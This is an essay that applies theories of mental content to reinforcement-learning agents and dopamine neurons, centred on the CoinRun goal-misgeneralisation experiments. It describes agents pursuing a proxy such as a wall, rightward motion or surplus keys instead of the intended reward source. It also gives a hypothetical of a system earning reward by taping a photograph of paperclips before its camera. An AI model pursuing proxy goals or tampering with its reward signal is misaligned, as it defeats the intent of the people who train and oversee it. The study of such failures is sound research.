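The critic predicts reward, which is a reason to think that reward is the content of any desire the agent has. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021), in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, interpret value estimates as representing goals in terms of expected outcomes, such as the long-term reward from grasping a leaf. They also argue that an agent's model of what will happen next represents states of the formal environment its designers specified, not real leaves and hands. This distinction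 matters less for a game-playing agent, because the coin exists only in a program.

But an amount of reward can't be the whole content of a desire. A £5 bid at an auction shows how much the bidder is willing to pay, but not for what. A value estimate combines an amount with a situation, and the object of a desire would have to come from the situation. De Font-Reaulx rejects reward as the object for a different reason. On his view, reward signals only provide information about value.

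Theories of mental content give different answers. On a simple causal theory, a state is about whatever reliably causes it. Coins and edges both raise V, so its content would be "coin or edge". Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If foxes seen at night sometimes make someone think "dog", the theory implies that the thought is about dogs or foxes, so applying it to a fox is never a mistake. *Situated Neural Representations* defines the content of a neural state as its power to track a target, predict how the target will change, and guide behaviour with respect to it. Because this definition includes behaviour, it would favour whichever object the agent pursues.

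On a teleological theory, a state's content depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do. In the version that Pain and Mann use, a sender produces a signal and a receiver acts on it, and both have functions that come from natural selection, learning or design. This suggests that the content concerns the coin, because the weights grew through reward and the reward came from the coin. Approaching the edge helped only because the coin was there. Shea's theory also favours correlations that explain success directly over those that explain it through a further correlation.

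The teleological answer also helps explain the agent's failures. Shea thinks correct representation should explain successful behaviour and misrepresentation should explain failure. Suppose the agent goes to an edge with no coin and gets nothing. If its high value estimate represented a coin, the estimate was wrong, which explains the failure, but if it represented the edge, the estimate was right and the failure remains unexplained.

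However, this argument would also apply to a critic that gave the edge a weight of 1 and the coin a weight of 0. The agent would then count as representing coins even though coins had no effect on its value estimates. Some teleological theorists accept a similar result for frogs. Frogs snap at small dark moving things, but on these theories they represent those things as flies or food.

On an interpretationist theory, an agent has whatever desires make the best sense of its behaviour. During training, a desire for the coin and a desire for the edge explain the agent's behaviour equally well. If the agent later runs past the coin to reach the edge, the best interpretation is that it wants the edge. On this theory, the critic's features affect what the agent wants only if they affect what it does.

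So the same agent could want the coin or the edge, depending on the theory of content. The theories would agree much more often about an agent whose training had separated the coin from the edge.

### What CoinRun agents learned

The CoinRun experiment was a real version of this example. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents on levels where the coin gave a reward of 10 and lay beside a wall. When the coin was moved, the agents still ran to the right. The paper calls this goal misgeneralisation, because the agents still play competently but pursue the wrong goal.

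The critic's behaviour makes it harder to argue that such an agent still wants the coin and just has a habit of running right. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. In terms of the two-feature example, nearly all the weight was on the edge.

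They also made attribution maps, which show how much the value would change if each part of the picture changed slightly. If the critic is a weighted sum of features, this measure is just each feature's weight. The CoinRun maps highlighted the end wall at least as much as the coin. The comparison with and without the coin is better evidence of whether the coin mattered, because a map shows only the effect of tiny changes to one picture, and a network can respond very differently when the whole coin disappears.

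The actor pursued something different from what the critic valued. Langosco's team let the agent pass through the end wall into more space beyond it. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, the agent went straight through and kept moving right. The coin produced the reward, but the critic assigned the highest value to the moment just before the wall.

The same error can train the actor and the critic differently because, in training, getting closer to the wall also meant moving right. An actor that simply moved right would get the same positive errors as one that headed for the wall. These two actors would behave differently only beyond the wall, where the agent had never been. If the agent had continued to learn there, a fall in value from 9 to 4 would have produced an error of about −5, and the actor would have begun to grow less likely to go through.

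Each theory therefore identifies a different object of the agent's desire. The original reward theory comes closest to identifying the coin, although the game's code produces the reward and the agent's own representation of the coin may play no part. Pober's theory favours the wall, and the motivational view favours moving right. But moving right isn't something an agent can finish. According to Shea, some philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, think a state represents a goal only if it produces behaviour until the system detects that it has reached the goal. The CoinRun actor showed no sign of stopping anywhere. Shea doesn't require a system to detect success, and treats keeping track of it as an additional level of sophistication.

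Langosco and colleagues also developed a mathematical way to interpret behaviour. They calculated how probable an agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal, and how probable if it were following an arbitrary rule. They tested this in a small grid where every accessible square was a possible goal. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better fit.

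| Path | Pursuing a goal | Following an arbitrary rule | Probability that it has a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Gets stuck when it starts from a new place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |

The method correctly treats the first path as goal-directed even though the goal has moved. But it can only identify goals on its list, which here were squares, so it couldn't identify an agent's desire for a coin unless coins were listed. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that assigning sensible initial probabilities to goals in general is hard, and that the calculation soon becomes impractical for complex environments.

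### How varied training changes the goal

The agents went for the coin much more reliably when 2 per cent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more of these levels helped further. The two-feature critic shows why so few could be enough. Suppose 1 per cent of trials show the coin alone, with a reward of 1, and another 1 per cent show the edge alone, with no reward. Let D be the coin's weight minus the edge's. Trials with both features don't change D, but the other trials move it towards 1. Averaged over all trials, each trial closes 0.01α of the remaining gap. With α = 0.1, the gap halves about every 700 trials.

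*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment and found that agents trained with coins at varying positions in only the rightmost 20 per cent of a level could later find coins anywhere in the level.

In another of Langosco's experiments, agents learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the team placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the agents still tended to navigate by location unless the region was quite large. A rule that is nearly right produces only small or rare errors, so training does little to replace it.

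*CoinRun* (2023) describes an agent that trained on levels where the coin lay at the edge, then continued to learn, without rewards, on levels where the coin lay elsewhere. It learned to go for the coin. The rewards from its original training were equally consistent with going for the coin or the edge, so its choice of the coin must be due to the algorithm and the new levels.

The same paper also gives a reason to be careful about inferring desires from scores. A standard agent got the coin 3.63 per cent more often than the baseline. According to the paper, it is plausible that the agent had just learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, so this small difference may not mean that the coin attracted it.

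Sometimes training doesn't single out one correct content for a desire. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89 per cent of 102 cases, excluding those where it had to pass the line to get there. In training, the yellow line had always produced the reward, and its colour and shape had always occurred together. On a teleological theory, the desire can be for the coin rather than the edge because the coin produced the reward, but the same reasoning doesn't favour yellow things over lines.

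Petersen describes a more troubling version of this ambiguity. A system gets reward when its camera shows huge piles of paperclips, but it could earn the same reward by taping a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera. Paperclips and images of paperclips would normally occur together in training, like the coin and the edge, so the rewards alone wouldn't determine which the system was pursuing.

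An agent can also learn to pursue the means instead of the end. In a game with keys and chests, Langosco's team rewarded agents only for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the test reversed this ratio, agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. A critic that adds a fixed amount for every key would encourage this. With four keys and two chests worth 1 each, it could predict a total reward of 4 when the agent can earn only 2.

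### Dopamine errors about particular features

Individual dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal. This matters if the content of a desire depends on features, because we could learn very little about that content from a single error for the whole brain. The Transmitter describes a 2019 study in which Ben Engelhard, Nathaniel Daw, Ilana Witten and their colleagues recorded dopamine neurons as mice navigated a virtual maze. Some neurons responded to visual cues, and others to movement or to cognitive aspects of the task. Their responses to reward were much more alike.

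In 2024, Daw, Witten and colleagues proposed that each neuron computes an error from only some of the brain's features. If there are N features and each has its own neuron, neuron i computes

δᵢ = r/N + wᵢ(γxᵢ′ − xᵢ)

where xᵢ is the feature's present activity and xᵢ′ its activity at the next step. Every neuron receives an equal share of the reward but subtracts only its own feature's contribution to the prediction. Adding up all the neurons gives the ordinary error δ.

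The coin example would have two neurons. When the agent approaches a coin that is away from the edge, the coin neuron signals 0.5 and the edge neuron signals 0. When it approaches the edge and no coin is there, the coin neuron signals 0 and the edge neuron signals 0.5. The total is 0.5 in both cases, so a researcher would have to record the neurons separately to tell which feature caused it.

When the agent then gets the lone coin, each neuron receives 0.5 of the reward. The coin neuron had already predicted 0.5, so its error is 0. The edge neuron had predicted 0, so its error is 0.5, even though there is no edge nearby. So a neuron can have an error about a feature that isn't present.

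The researchers tested the model on data from the maze, where mice had to turn towards the side on which they had seen more towers. Many neurons responded to towers on one side only. They responded more strongly when that side was already ahead, so that another tower made a correct choice more likely, than when it was behind. Simple visual responses shouldn't depend on how many towers the mouse had already seen, but this pattern fits the idea that the neurons signal each tower's contribution to expected reward. Joshua Dudman, who favours a different account of dopamine, told The Transmitter that the model fits the data qualitatively but not quantitatively.

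Other studies provide indirect support. *Pre-existing visual responses in a projection-defined dopamine population explain individual learning trajectories* found visual responses in dopamine neurons that supply the dorsomedial striatum. The model predicts this, because that part of the striatum also responds to visual stimuli before training. But the study notes that the signals could instead come from the superior colliculus, a visual area of the midbrain. *Dopamine neuron ensembles signal the content of sensory prediction errors* (Stalnaker, Howard and colleagues, 2019) concludes that groups of dopamine neurons carry information about both what an event was and whether it was unexpected.

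Similar errors occur outside the dopamine system. *Feature-specific prediction errors and surprise across macaque fronto-striatal circuits* reports neurons in four frontal and striatal areas that signaled errors specific to features of the stimulus a monkey was attending to. Errors about the kind of feature that mattered for reward were the most common. On average, the feature-specific signals appeared shortly after more general ones.

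It is unclear whether the animal uses this extra information. In the main version of the model, the dopamine from different neurons mixes before it changes connections, so the brain learns only from the total. In another version, some signals stay separate. This version can be tested, because if it is right, a cue that already predicts reward should fail to block learning about a second cue whose errors travel by a separate route.

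A feature-specific error, whether in a simulated agent or a mouse's neuron, also doesn't prove a desire for that feature. In a simulation of the maze, the individual errors partly followed a repeating pattern on the walls that had nothing to do with reward. Such irrelevant signals can cancel out when the errors are added together.

### Changing a feature to test for a desire

Recordings and attribution maps can suggest what a desire is about, but changing a feature is a stronger test. If an agent wants coins because of how its critic represents them, changing the coin feature should alter both the temporal-difference error and what the agent pursues, in ways researchers can predict.

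The test has to involve the error because value estimates alone can mislead. Reward shaping lets a designer move value from the critic into the reward without changing how an agent learns or behaves. In the coin example, the designer could set the potential Φ to 0.5 near the edge and 0 elsewhere, and lower the critic's weight for the edge from 0.5 to 0. The new critic appears to value only the coin, but the agent now gets a reward of 0.5 for approaching the edge, and every error stays the same. Someone who read only the critic's weights would conclude that the agent's desires had changed.

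The test also has to involve behaviour because an agent can act without using its critic's predictions. Suppose a researcher changes the coin's weight from 0.5 to −0.5, so that approaching the coin alone gives an error of −0.5. This should affect the next choice of an agent like Tan's, which chooses by comparing predicted rewards. It should affect a PPO agent's behaviour only if learning continues, because the actor doesn't use the critic's predictions to choose actions.

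Removing the coin feature would be less informative if the actor uses it too. The agent might stop going to coins only because it could no longer detect them, just as someone wearing a blindfold may walk past a cake they want. A better experiment would switch the feature on at a spot with no coin. If the feature gives the agent its goal, the error should rise as the agent approaches that spot, and the agent should go there as if it contained a coin. Switching on an unrelated feature just as strongly shouldn't have this effect.

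The language-model experiments described earlier meet only part of this standard. The feature in Llama tracked the temporal-difference error itself, not something Llama might have wanted, and the "value neurons" may matter for a model's performance without identifying a goal.

The standard CoinRun agent fails the test for both obvious objects, the coin and the wall. Adding a coin has no discernible effect on its value estimates and little or none on where it goes. The wall does affect the estimates, and therefore the error, but the agent runs through it. An agent trained with randomly placed coins is a better candidate because it follows the coin when the coin moves. Researchers could test whether the coin also affects its critic's value estimates by repeating the comparison of images with and without a coin.

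If both did, this would show that the agent pursues the coin and not the edge, but it might still be responding to any round yellow object. Changing the coin's colour and shape separately would narrow this down, but might not give a single answer, because two descriptions can fit everything an agent has encountered and every change a researcher has tried.
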